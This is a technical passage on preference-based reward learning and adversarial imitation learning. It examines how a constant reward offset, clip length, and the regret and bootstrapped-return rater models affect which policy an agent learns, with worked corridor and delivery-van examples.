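Removing the endings stops a constant from changing which policy is best, but the agent may still not find that policy. The agents in these maze experiments updated their value estimates for all 30 cells many times per step, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone also tried an algorithm that mostly updates cells near the agent, as many common methods do. In the same endless maze at γ = 0.99, the agent took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, up from 93. Knox and Stone suspect that the positive rewards are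 again responsible. All value estimates start at zero, so positive rewards make visited cells look better than unvisited ones, and the agent stays near them. A constant can therefore slow learning even in a task that passes the same-length test.

These results don't carry over directly to preference-based learning. A person who picks the better of two clips doesn't express approval on an absolute scale, so there is no particular reason to expect the learned rewards to lean positive. But Knox and colleagues report the same kind of failure with comparisons. In their grid worlds where episodes can end, rewards fitted under the partial-return model performed catastrophically with both simulated and human preferences, unless the researchers applied a stopgap correction.

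### Learned rewards that have only one sign

Imitation learning experiments isolate the effect of the reward's sign more cleanly, because the two most common reward formulas each have a fixed sign. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that an action in a given state came from the expert, and the agent gets more reward when D is higher. The reward is commonly either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. If the discriminator has learned nothing and always outputs 0.5, the first formula gives a constant 0.69 per step, which is purely a survival bonus, and the second gives a constant −0.69, which is purely a step penalty.

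Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on this constant positive reward in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Without demonstrations or a trained discriminator, the agent reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's and higher than that of an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Jena and colleagues found that a constant negative reward was enough to teach an agent to finish the task in simple grid worlds where episodes end only at the goal. A good score on such benchmarks may therefore come more from the sign of the reward than from anything the method learned from the expert.

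A reward with the wrong sign hurts the agent as much as one with the right sign helps it. Kostrikov and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible. When they used the positive reward and left the reward after termination at zero, the agent failed completely, despite 600 human demonstrations.

Jena and colleagues explain such failures with an idealised discriminator that pays R for each action the expert would take and 0 for any other. Suppose the agent is one step from the goal. Taking the expert's action earns R and ends the episode. The agent could instead take a wrong action, then a right one that brings it back, and so on forever, which earns

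$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R$$

This is at least R whenever γ is about 0.618 or more. At γ = 0.99, it is nearly 50R, even though the agent acts like the expert only half the time. Kostrikov and colleagues reach a similar result without assuming a perfect discriminator. In their three-state example at γ = 0.99, going around a loop once lowers the return only if the loop's first move earns less than about 2% of the reward for the final move to the goal. At the discriminator's optimum, that move earns about 63%.

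Rewards that are always negative avoid this problem but create another when a task can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues found that agents trained with negative rewards learned poor policies in three such grid worlds. In one, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In another, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. The third has a goal and pools of lava, and touching either ends the episode. Each result averages only three training runs, though the failures are the ones the tipping-point formula predicts.

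Jena and colleagues recommend a reward that can be positive or negative, log D − log(1 − D). In the idealised version, it gives R for an expert action and −R for any other. With this reward, the loop next to the goal has a negative return, so finishing is always better. Doubling the earlier rewards of R and 0 and subtracting R from each gives R and −R. Doubling every reward does not change the best policy, so the whole improvement comes from subtracting the constant, which could not have been learned from equal-length comparisons.

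A formula that allows both signs can still produce unbalanced rewards in practice. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents trained with this same formula often learned to end their episodes early instead of imitating the expert. This happened because the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy behaviour early in training, so most rewards are negative. The researchers' remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state as well.

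*Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2020) tested imitation in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land between two flags. With the usual endings, which include crashes and successful landings, two versions of GAIL with non-negative rewards scored about as well as the human expert, who averaged 254. When a successful landing was the only ending before the time limit, their averages fell to −7 and 4. This fits the survival account, since only landing could now stop the agent from collecting more rewards before time ran out.

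In a third version, every episode ran to the time limit, and GAIL still sometimes hovered at the goal instead of landing. Wang and colleagues call this survival bias too, but by the same-length condition, a constant cannot make hovering better than landing here. They also found that after touchdown, GAIL's learned reward for switching the engines off was only slightly higher than its reward for the other actions. This small difference is a more likely explanation, and subtracting a constant would not have changed it.

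## Choosing segment length, and whether to compare unequal lengths

As long as both clips in a pair have the same length, people's preferences can't reveal the constant reward offset, whatever that length is. Designers can therefore choose the length on other grounds, mainly how well people can judge the clips and how much information each answer provides.

Comparisons between clips of unequal length can reveal the constant reward offset only if people judge clips by their partial returns, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

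### What a longer clip buys and costs

Christiano and colleagues found that with short clips, raters took a while just to understand the situation, whereas with longer clips the answering time grew roughly linearly with length. They tried to use the shortest clips for which this linear growth held. This rule is sensible because lengthening a clip adds little answering time below that point, but reduces the number of answers per hour above it.

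A longer clip also gives more context. Christiano and colleagues' raters often found longer clips of Atari games easier to compare. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Longer clips contain more events, so where points are rare, two clips are more likely to differ in score than two single frames, which will usually both score zero.

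Comparisons between single-transition clips also contain no information about the discount factor, which only affects rewards after the first. Knox and colleagues count this as a separate way the partial-return model can fail to identify the best policy.

The main drawback of longer clips is harder credit assignment, which means working out which steps made a clip preferred. A comparison only gives information about the clips' total rewards. If one five-step clip scores 1 more than another, a single step may account for the whole difference, or each step may contribute 0.2. Comparisons that show the same steps in different combinations can distinguish these cases, but longer clips leave more possibilities to rule out. Longer clips also mean fewer clips per recording, since 10,000 steps can be cut into 2,000 separate clips of 5 steps but only 200 of 50.

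### Experiments with a common length

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the extreme case by replacing clips with single frames on their simulated robotics tasks. They gave each version 700 simulated answers and averaged the results over five training runs. Clips performed much better, and single frames would have needed many more comparisons to match them. The simulated rater always had access to the true reward, so a lack of context could not have affected its answers, and the advantage must have come from how much information each answer gave the reward model. From their work with human raters, they also concluded that longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame.

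That distinction explains why later experiments seem to disagree. Knox and colleagues kept the number of answers fixed and found that longer segments helped. They tried lengths from 1 to 20 in 30 randomly generated grid worlds, with datasets of 3 to 3,000 comparisons. Each segment was a series of random actions from a random starting cell. A simulated rater compared the segments' partial returns, either without mistakes or with mistakes at the rates the logistic model predicts. The researchers then counted the grid worlds in which the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour.

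Knox and colleagues summarised the results with Kendall's τ, which measures how well two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. They ranked five lengths (1, 2, 3, 10 and 20), so a τ of 0.8 means that the longer length did better in nine of the ten pairings. Averaged over the seven dataset sizes, τ was 0.80 without mistakes and 0.51 with them, both statistically significant (p = 0.016). τ does not measure the size of the gains, which they judged to be large without mistakes and smaller with them.

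Part of this benefit may come from the constant c. A longer random walk is more likely to end the episode before the segment is over, leaving the segment with fewer live steps. If each random step has a 2% chance of ending the episode, a one-step segment can never end early, but about 4% of three-step segments do, 17% of ten-step segments and 32% of twenty-step segments. Datasets with longer segments would then contain many more pairs with different numbers of live steps, which provide information about c.

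An example adapted from Knox and colleagues shows how much this can matter. An agent can give up at once for a reward of −10, or take a two-step route to the end. The route is the better choice if each step gives −4, for a return of −8, but the worse one if each step gives −6, for a return of −12. A rater who sees one-step clips and always picks the higher reward gives the same answers in both cases, since −4 and −6 are both better than −10. With two-step clips, the rater can compare the whole route with a clip in which the agent gives up on its first step and does nothing on its second, and the answers differ between the two cases. But this comparison works because one clip has two live steps and the other has one. If every clip had two live steps, the answers would be the same in both cases.

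Knox and colleagues ran the same sweep with their regret model, whose predictions do change when a constant is added to the reward. Without mistakes, τ was only 0.25 and not significant, which would be expected if longer segments helped mainly by revealing c. With mistakes, τ was 0.47, close to the partial-return figure, although the gain looked minor. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much longer segments would help if none of them ended early.

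In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) instead kept the amount of footage roughly fixed. They tested their method, which learns from a fixed set of recordings, on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each time they halved the segment length, they doubled the number of comparisons, so 10,000 pairs of 64-step segments became 20,000 pairs of 32-step segments. They then trained policies on the learned per-step scores, as standard systems do. Performance fell sharply once segments were longer than one step, and most of the drop had occurred by a length of about 16.

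Taranovic and colleagues' own method avoids much of this loss by giving every action in a segment the same weight, based on the segment's total score. Its performance varied much less with segment length. With 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, it succeeded in 78% of attempts, compared with 63% to 67% when the policy learned from the scores of single steps. They point out that their recordings favour this approach. Each recording comes from a policy of roughly constant skill, so a good segment consists mostly of good actions. Their scores also represent how good an action is relative to the alternatives, not its reward, so the exact numbers may not carry over to ordinary reward learning. The credit-assignment problem still applies there, because both kinds of score are fitted as sums over whole segments.

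A third approach is to fix the rater's viewing time and ask which length makes best use of it. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume that a rater adds up the discounted rewards in a clip and then adds an estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong by up to ν. Their algorithm learns a policy directly from the comparisons without fitting a reward. If raters can view N steps in total, each clip has L steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating a policy's value is at most

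$$\nu\,\gamma^{L-1} + \frac{\sqrt{L\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{(1-\gamma)\,\sqrt{N}}$$

The first term shrinks as L grows, because the rater's guess about the future then applies to a later, more heavily discounted point. The second term grows with L, because a fixed viewing budget covers fewer clips when they are longer, and an average over fewer clips is noisier. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, ν = 2 and N = 10,000, the bound is 2.19 for one-step clips, falls to a minimum of 1.12 at around 23 steps, and rises to 1.25 at 40 steps. With four times the viewing budget, the minimum moves to about 31 steps.

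Assmus and colleagues tested this pattern on the running robot HalfCheetah, with segments of 5 to 40 steps, six viewing budgets and 4,000 training runs per setting. The best length rose with the budget, as the formula predicts. The simulated rater used the actual reward from the rest of the recording as its estimate of the future, so the experiment did not measure how badly people misjudge the future.

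*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* found similar results with segments of 25 and 200 steps on most of the simulated walking tasks it tested. It also reports its main results under two setups, each with 2,000 comparisons from a scripted rater. Average returns over five training runs were as follows:

| Group of four tasks | 200-step segments | 25-step segments |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah (running robot) | 622 | 645 |
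| Walker (two-legged robot) | 763 | 699 |
| Quadruped (four-legged robot) | 847 | 826 |
| PointMass (finding a place in a maze) | 571 | 501 |

The columns differ in data as well as segment length. The 25-step comparisons came from the same 400 segments, while the 200-step segments came from a dataset of five million steps. Even so, the gaps are small for an eightfold difference in length, perhaps because walking is repetitive and a short clip already shows a full stride. The clearest exception among the walking tasks was ordinary walking by the two-legged robot, where the return fell from 962 to 787. In the maze, 25 steps often didn't show where the agent was heading, though the agent also rarely visited some of the goals in the recordings.

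All these measured comparisons used simulated raters, so they give some evidence about how much information an answer provides, but little about how reliably people judge long clips. A builder could run a small pilot, timing raters at several clip lengths and asking some questions twice to check their consistency. The evidence favours longer clips when the number of answers is the main limit than when viewing time is.

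### Estimating the constant from a short clip and a long one

Suppose a system has fitted a reward to equal-length comparisons, so the differences between rewards are right but the constant is arbitrary. Raters then compare a long clip of n_L steps with a short one of n_S steps, and the fitted reward gives these clips scores of R_L and R_S. Let P be the share of raters who prefer the long clip, and c the correction that every fitted reward needs. If people judge by partial return, the logistic comparison model gives

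$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = (R_L + c\,n_L) - (R_S + c\,n_S)$$

and solving for c gives

$$c = \frac{\log\frac{P}{1-P} - (R_L - R_S)}{n_L - n_S}$$

Take a 10-step clip with a fitted score of 4 and a 5-step clip with a fitted score of 2. The uncorrected reward predicts that 88% of raters will prefer the longer clip. Suppose only 27 out of 100 do. The left side of the first equation is then about −1, so

$$c = \frac{-1 - (4 - 2)}{10 - 5} = -0.6$$

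Subtracting 0.6 from every reward changes the scores to −2 and −1. The average reward per step in both clips falls from +0.4 to −0.2, so an apparent survival bonus becomes a penalty for each step.

With 100 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from about −0.69 to −0.51, which is enough to establish the sign of the average step's reward. If the clips had differed by only one step, the same split among the raters would have given an interval five times as wide. But a very large difference in length doesn't help either. At −0.2 per step, a clip with 50 extra steps scores 10 lower, and the model predicts that only about one rater in 22,000 would choose it. If all 100 answers favored the shorter clip, we would learn that the extra steps lower the score, but not by how much.

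The interval also assumes that the fitted scores are correct. If the fitted score difference between the two clips is off by 1, the estimate of c is off by 0.2. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task. The corridor can tolerate an offset of almost 1, but in the delivery task with two neighbouring coins, any positive offset keeps the agent there forever.

A builder doesn't have to do this calculation separately. If the training data include pairs of unequal length, ordinary fitting adjusts the constant along with everything else. For a bias b added to every reward, the gradient from one comparison is

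$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial b} = \left[P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) - \mu_1\right](n_1 - n_2)$$

which is zero for clips of equal length but generally not for others. The code has to sum the rewards in each clip. If it averages them, adding c to every reward raises both averages by c, and the constant cancels again even when the lengths differ. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* averages over each segment in this way, which is harmless there because all the segments in a comparison have the same length.

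### Whether people add up rewards

The estimate depends on the assumption that raters add up the rewards in each clip. They might instead judge the agent's average performance, or mainly notice how the clip ends. The corridor example, where every step has a true reward of −1, shows how wrong the estimate can be in those cases.

Suppose raters compare a one-step clip with a two-step clip, and the agent moves forward in both. The clips can start in the same cell, with the agent going from cell 3 to cell 2 in one and from cell 3 to cell 1 in the other. Or they can end in the same cell, with the agent going from cell 2 to cell 1 in one and from cell 3 to cell 1 in the other. The table shows the reward per step that a program would infer if it assumed that raters add up the rewards in each clip.

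| What raters actually respond to | Clips with the same start | Clips with the same end |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the rewards | −1 | −1 |
| Average reward per step | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the last cell | +1 | 0 |
| Sum of the rewards plus value of the last cell | 0 | −1 |

Raters who judge clips by average reward see no difference between these two, because every step is equally bad. They choose each clip half the time, so the program estimates the extra step's reward as zero. The same would happen if the true reward were +1 at every step, or −5 at every step. When both clips have the same average reward, the inferred average is always zero, and collecting more answers doesn't correct the error.

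Raters who judge clips only by their endings cause more harm when the clips start in the same place. The longer clip gets closer to the goal, so 73% of these raters prefer it, and the program infers a reward of +1 per step. If the builder applies this correction to the whole corridor, the best policy is never to reach the goal. This bias is likely in any task where the agent makes progress, because longer clips tend to end in better states.

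Comparing clips with the same ending removes that source of bias. The builder can make such a pair by cutting the beginning off a long clip, so that the two differ only in the longer one's extra opening steps. Knox and colleagues made their early-terminating segments in much the same way, by varying how long before the end of the episode a clip started. As the table shows, this design gives the right answer for people who consider both the rewards and the final state, but it cannot help with people who average.

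There is evidence that people do both. Psychologists use the term duration neglect for the tendency to give little weight to how long an experience lasted. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed people pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths. Length had little effect on their overall ratings, which looked more like an average of a few moments than a sum. In another 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues asked people to hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds, and in a second trial for the same 60 seconds plus 30 more while the water warmed slightly. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial. A program that assumed they were adding up rewards would infer that the last 30 seconds were pleasant.

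These people were judging their own feelings. Someone comparing two robots may care about speed, especially if the instructions mention it, so the size of the effect could be quite different. Knox and colleagues' data on human preferences are more relevant here, although their clips had only three steps. They fitted a model with separate weights for the rewards in a clip and the values of its first and last states. The last state's value received a weight of 0.32, compared with 0.34 for the rewards, so at least the ending mattered to these raters.

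Automated raters can have the same problem. In an experiment on making a language model less toxic, Assmus and colleagues compared single sentences, which can differ in length. A classifier rated each sentence's toxicity from 0 to 1. This score applies to the whole sentence and is not a sum over its words, so the comparisons would be a poor way to estimate a constant reward per word. Their algorithm doesn't need that constant because it doesn't fit a reward.

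Before relying on any estimate of c, a builder can use pairs of equal-length clips to check whether raters average rewards instead of adding them up. Suppose two 5-step clips are alike except that the agent picks up an extra coin in one of them, and 73% of raters prefer that clip. The coin is then worth 1. The builder then repeats the test with 10-step clips that also differ by one coin. If raters add up rewards, 73% should again prefer the clip with the extra coin. If they average, the coin counts for half as much in the longer clip, and the share should drop to about 62%. Inattention could cause a similar drop, since a coin is easier to miss in a longer clip, but either explanation is a reason not to trust the estimate.

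If the share holds steady, the builder can reasonably estimate c from a few hundred comparisons between clips of unequal length with the same ending, alongside a main dataset of equal-length pairs. If the share drops, adding more unequal pairs would make the builder more confident in a wrong estimate of c.

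## Choosing what people are assumed to judge

A constant reward offset cancels out of comparisons between clips of equal length because the software scores each clip by its partial return. This assumes that people judge clips the same way. Under other assumptions, the same answers from raters can reveal the offset, but either the software has to do more computation or the builder has to assume more about what raters know.

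### Three scores for the same clip

Knox and colleagues propose scoring a segment by its regret, which measures how much return its actions give up compared with the best available ones. Write V*(s) for the value of state s under the best policy for the reward r. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a segment with n transitions is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\right]$$

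The first term is the best return available from the segment's first state. The bracketed term is the reward the agent collected in the segment plus the best return still available from its last state. Lower regret is better, so the probability that a person prefers σ₁ is the logistic function of regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁).

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, leave out the start state and score a segment by its bootstrapped return:

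$$B(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n)$$

Here V(s) is the future return the person expects from state s, whether or not that expectation is correct. Marklund and Van Roy's definition covers segments of any finite length, so the two segments in a pair can differ in length.

The table compares the three scores on two clips that start in cell 2 of the corridor and last two steps. In one, the agent goes forward twice and reaches the goal. In the other, it goes back to cell 3 and then bumps into the wall. The table scores both clips with a reward of −1 per step, and again with +1 per step after adding an offset of 2. Without discounting, an agent earning +1 per step could collect an infinite return, so the table uses γ = 0.9 and multiplies the last state's value by γ². The bootstrapped return uses the optimal values for each reward.

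| Score | −1 per step: towards / away | Prefer towards | +1 per step: towards / away | Prefer towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1.90 / −1.90 | 50% | 1.90 / 1.90 | 50% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 / 2.20 | 90% | 8.10 / 0 | 0.03% |
| Bootstrapped return | −1.90 / −4.10 | 90% | 1.90 / 10 | 0.03% |

Partial return gives the same prediction for both rewards. The other two scores give opposite predictions for the two rewards, because at +1 per step the best policy is to stay away from the goal. If nine in ten raters prefer the clip that reaches the goal, fitting a reward using regret will rule out +1.

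Regret can reveal an offset even when the best actions stay the same. In the corridor, lowering the reward from −1 to −2 per step doubles every regret and raises the prediction from 90% to 99%. But if all trajectories from each state have the same length, the offset is harmless. It also leaves regret unchanged, because adding c to every reward raises V*(s₀) and the bracket by equal amounts.

The effect of a constant offset on bootstrapped return depends on whether V changes with the reward. In the table it does, because V is the optimal value function for that reward. Marklund and Van Roy instead fit V separately, since it represents a person's beliefs. If V stays fixed while every reward rises by c, the offset cancels between clips of equal length, as it does with partial return, so their model needs clips of unequal length to determine the constant.

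Regret and bootstrapped return also give different predictions when clips start in different places. Suppose one clip shows a single step from cell 3 to cell 2, and another shows a single step from cell 1 to cell 2. With no discounting and a reward of −1 per step, both clips have a bootstrapped return of −3. Their regrets are 0 and 2, so the regret model predicts that 88% of raters prefer the step towards the goal.

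### Why regret identifies the best policies

Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on regret are enough to identify the set of optimal policies. They assume, as in their test of partial return, that the dataset contains every possible pair of n-step segments infinitely often.

The true reward predicts the preference probabilities in this dataset perfectly, so any reward that fits best must predict the same ones. The model gives a segment a probability above one half of being preferred exactly when its regret is lower than the other segment's. The fitted reward and the true reward therefore rank all segments by regret in the same order.

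A segment's regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all the segment's actions are optimal. The segments at the top of the shared ranking are therefore the optimal ones under both rewards. Every optimal action appears in at least one of these segments, because an agent can take that action and continue optimally. So the two rewards have the same optimal actions in every state, and hence the same optimal policies.

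The argument uses only the ranking, so it also works for raters who never make mistakes, and it doesn't require knowing the discount factor. It doesn't recover the reward function. Two reward functions can have the same best policies in the environment where people gave their answers but different best policies in other environments.

The proof assumes that raters recognise optimal behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy use a small grid containing a treasure to show what can go wrong. A person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and therefore prefers clips in which it goes left. If the software is given the real layout and is designed as if the person knew it too, it infers that the left edge itself is rewarding.

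When outcomes depend partly on chance, a good outcome does not imply a good decision. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins probably still made a poor decision. To judge decisions rather than luck, Knox and colleagues define the regret of one transition as V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A preference model based on this regret assumes that raters prefer a sensible decision that turned out badly to a foolish one that turned out well. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface.

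The fitting is also harder. Each candidate reward has its own optimal values, so in principle the program has to solve a planning problem every time it adjusts the reward. Knox and colleagues avoid this with successor features, which are the expected totals of each reward feature under a given policy. For a linear reward, multiplying these totals by the candidate's weights and adding the results gives the policy's value immediately. The program does this for a library of policies and uses approximately the highest value as V*.

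The library for the delivery task came from 70 randomly generated reward functions. The reward had only six features, yet the loss repeatedly fell and then spiked during training, so the researchers kept the reward with the lowest loss. The library also has to contain policies that never end the episode. Without them, the program would underestimate how attractive a positive offset makes endless loops, which is one of the errors that regret is supposed to expose.

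The human evidence favours regret over partial return, though neither predicts people's preferences well. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned the delivery task's rewards as amounts of money. On held-out answers, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The 50 people were also selected from 143 participants, after the researchers excluded 58 for poor scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep.

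The model with separately fitted weights, which showed that endings matter to raters, had a loss of 0.55, slightly better than regret's. Its weight for the start state's value was −0.18, about half the size of its weight for the rewards, whereas regret requires the two to be equal in size. For the two clips that end in cell 2, the fitted model predicts that 59% of raters prefer the step towards the goal, compared with 50% under bootstrapped return and 88% under regret.

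Knox and colleagues also tested both models on 100 random grid worlds, using simulated raters who followed whichever model the software was fitting. With 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in 83 worlds and the partial return model did so in 73. With 3,000, the counts were 96 and 91. Some clips ended early, so the partial return comparisons contained some information about the offset.

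### When people judge by regret and the software adds up rewards

Most systems assume that raters judge by partial return, regardless of how they actually judge. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what such a system learns from people who judge by regret.

The two models have the same form, because each adds up one number per transition and applies the logistic function to the difference between the totals. Under partial return, the number is the reward. Under regret, it is the optimal advantage,

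$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

which is the regret of one transition with its sign reversed. The fitting program only looks for numbers that explain the answers, so it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage and labels it a reward.

In the undiscounted corridor at −1 per step, every forward move has an advantage of 0. A back move has an advantage of −2, since it takes a step and adds another to undo it, and bumping into the wall has an advantage of −1. An agent trained with these advantages as rewards gets 0 for walking straight to the goal and less for anything else, so it learns the right policy.

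Using advantages as rewards works in general if the highest advantage in every state is exactly zero. No action has a positive reward, so no policy can earn more than zero in total. An agent earns exactly zero by always choosing actions with zero advantage, which are the optimal actions in the original task. This holds at any discount factor, and the agent can also learn quickly because it can judge each action by its immediate reward.

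The maximum advantage in each state should be 0, but the comparisons don't guarantee this because, as with rewards, a constant added to every advantage cancels between equal-length clips. The learned maximum could be 0.5 or −3, for example. Including clips that run past the end of the episode moves these maxima towards 0, but not all the way.

The effect of the shift depends on how the system uses the function. If the system skips reinforcement learning and chooses the action with the highest score in each state, the shift has no effect, because adding c to every action's score doesn't change which action scores highest. If it instead trains an agent on the scores as rewards, the agent collects c on every step before the episode ends, which again biases it for or against ending the episode.

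Knox and colleagues compared the two uses in 1,080 runs across 90 grid worlds, each at most five cells by two. They learned a function from 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons between segments of one or two steps, which simulated raters judged by regret, with or without mistakes. Ending the episode was optimal in 60 of the worlds, and moving forever was optimal in the other 30.

By the loop rule, an agent trained on the learned function avoids ending the episode if the best loop's total is positive and seeks an ending if it is negative. Knox and colleagues therefore predicted that using the function as a reward would do better than the greedy method when this bias suited the task, and worse when it didn't. The prediction held in 73 of the 75 runs in which the two methods performed differently. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal.

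The hypothesis came from an analysis of 90 small grids, apparently the same grids used in these runs, so the runs don't test it independently. But the loop rule gives a good reason to expect the pattern. The two methods performed equally well in the other 1,005 runs, which may help explain why systems that assume partial return often work. That frequency is probably weak evidence about larger tasks with human raters. Knox and colleagues couldn't explain what makes the best loop's total positive or negative, and they warn that an arbitrary bias towards or away from termination is common.

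The greedy method depends on people judging by regret. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, an agent in a good state can stay for a slightly negative reward or move to a bad state for a reward of 0, and every step in the bad state gives a reward of −1. Raters who judge one-step clips by partial return will tend to prefer the move. A greedy agent then moves to the bad state, while an agent trained on the same scores as rewards can learn to stay if it looks far enough ahead.

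A builder could also subtract the highest score in each state from all of that state's scores, so that every maximum becomes zero. In the 90 grids, this removed every difference between the two uses. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because it can change the best policy if people judge by partial return. In the example above, it would erase the difference between the good state and the bad one.

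The mismatch is more dangerous if people judge by bootstrapped return. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies software that assumes people judge by partial return and compares single steps from the same state. With unlimited data and rewards that depend only on the state, the software learns the person's value function plus a constant.

Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. The agent spends a long time in a waiting state with a reward of 0, passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward, then returns to the waiting state. The stepping stone has a high value because the goal comes next, so the software gives it a high reward. The agent can stay there indefinitely, so it does, receiving a true reward of −1 at every step, and no policy has a lower average reward. Correcting the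 constant wouldn't help, because the example ranks policies by their average reward over an endless run.

Regret avoids this failure because it subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves. Without discounting, each state's value is added once and subtracted once around a loop, so the agent gains nothing by returning to a promising state. Bootstrapped return doesn't subtract this value. The weights fitted to the delivery data fall between regret and bootstrapped return. In one-step clips, they would leave about two-fifths of each state's value in a loop's total, so real raters may cause a weaker version of the same problem.

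### Rewards measured against an expected average

If the software assumes that people judge clips by bootstrapped return, it can fit the reward and the person's expectations together. In their main theorem, Marklund and Van Roy assume that some reward function describes which endless futures the person prefers, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the endless future they imagine following it. Then some reward r and value function V together reproduce all the person's preferences between clips, and in any such pair, r also ranks the endless futures correctly.

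Comparing clips of unequal length can reveal the constant here. Skalse and colleagues compare a one-step clip with an empty one, and the same comparison works in this case. If the empty clip shows the state in which the one-step clip ends, V cancels and only the reward for the step remains.

The result may not be the reward the builder had in mind. An endless future can have an infinite total, so the theory measures each reward against the long-run average r̄ that the person expects:

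$$\tilde r(s, a) = r(s, a) - \bar r$$

Subtracting r̄ from the reward at every step is harmless if trajectories are endless, because every future loses the same amount at each step. But if episodes really end, −r̄ is a constant offset like any other.

Suppose a person imagines that the delivery van starts a new job whenever it makes a delivery or hits a sheep, and that each new job takes three moves. Two moves at −1 and a final one at +50 give an average of 16 per move. Subtracting this average from each reward changes an ordinary move to −17, the delivery to +34 and the sheep to −66. In the earlier case, the van is ten moves from its destination and one move from a sheep. Completing the delivery returns −119 and hitting the sheep returns −66, so the van hits the sheep.

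Hitting the sheep is the right decision in the world the person imagined. It carries a penalty of 50 but saves nine moves, enough for three quick deliveries worth 48 each. If the episode instead ends for good, there are no further deliveries, and the learned reward has led the van to the wrong choice.

The constant can also be correct, as it was when Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on a five-by-five grid. The reward was 1 in the goal cell and 0 elsewhere. Their simulated people expected the robot to reach the goal and stay there forever, which gives a long-run average reward of 1. The relative reward is therefore 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, like the corridor's reward when nothing is gained or lost after arrival.

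One of the simulated people knew the robot couldn't pass through walls, and the other believed it could. The method recovered the same rewards from both, with the typical error falling to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. Learning was slower when the expected future values were larger, and faster when both clips ended in the same state. But all the clips had the same length, and Marklund and Van Roy shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1 before measuring the error. The experiment therefore shows that the method can separate goals from mistaken beliefs, but doesn't test whether the method finds the constant reward offset.

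The theorem also requires that the long-run share of time the person expects the agent to spend in each state doesn't depend on where the agent starts. A task with separate endings for success and failure breaks this condition if the agent stays forever in whichever ending it reaches. A builder who uses this model therefore has to tell raters what follows an ending, such as a new job or nothing, and make the training algorithm treat endings the same way.

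## Representing the end of an episode with absorbing states

A builder can keep the partial-return model, which is simple to fit, and still determine the constant offset. To do this, the builder shows raters some clips in which the episode ends early and treats the rest of each such clip as time spent in the absorbing state at a reward of zero. These zeros provide a known reference value for all the other rewards in the fit.

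### Padding segments with zeros

Knox and colleagues propose this as a stopgap for systems that assume partial return. For segments of nominal length n, the procedure is as follows:

1. When cutting recordings into segments, keep those in which termination comes before the nth transition.
2. Pad each of them to n transitions with steps from the absorbing state to itself.
3. Fix the reward of the padding at zero, so that the reward model cannot assign it any other value.
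4. Sum the rewards in each segment and fit the model as usual.
5. Train the policy with a reward of zero after termination.

The last step needs no new code, since standard reinforcement learning already counts no reward after termination. The first step is easier to get wrong. A sampler that only cuts full-length windows from recordings discards every segment that terminates early, so the zero in step 3 never enters a comparison and has no effect. If the sampler lets windows run past the end and picks their starting points evenly, a fraction (n − 1)/T of the n-step windows from a T-step episode will contain padding. For 50-step windows, that is about 25% when episodes last 200 steps and 5% when they last 1,000.

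Suppose a segment has m live steps and n − m steps of padding. Adding c to every fitted reward changes only the live steps, so the partial return becomes

$$R'(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{m-1}(r_t + c) + (n-m)\cdot 0 = R(\sigma) + cm$$

For two segments with m₁ and m₂ live steps, the difference in scores is then

$$R'(\sigma_1) - R'(\sigma_2) = R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2) + c\,(m_1 - m_2)$$

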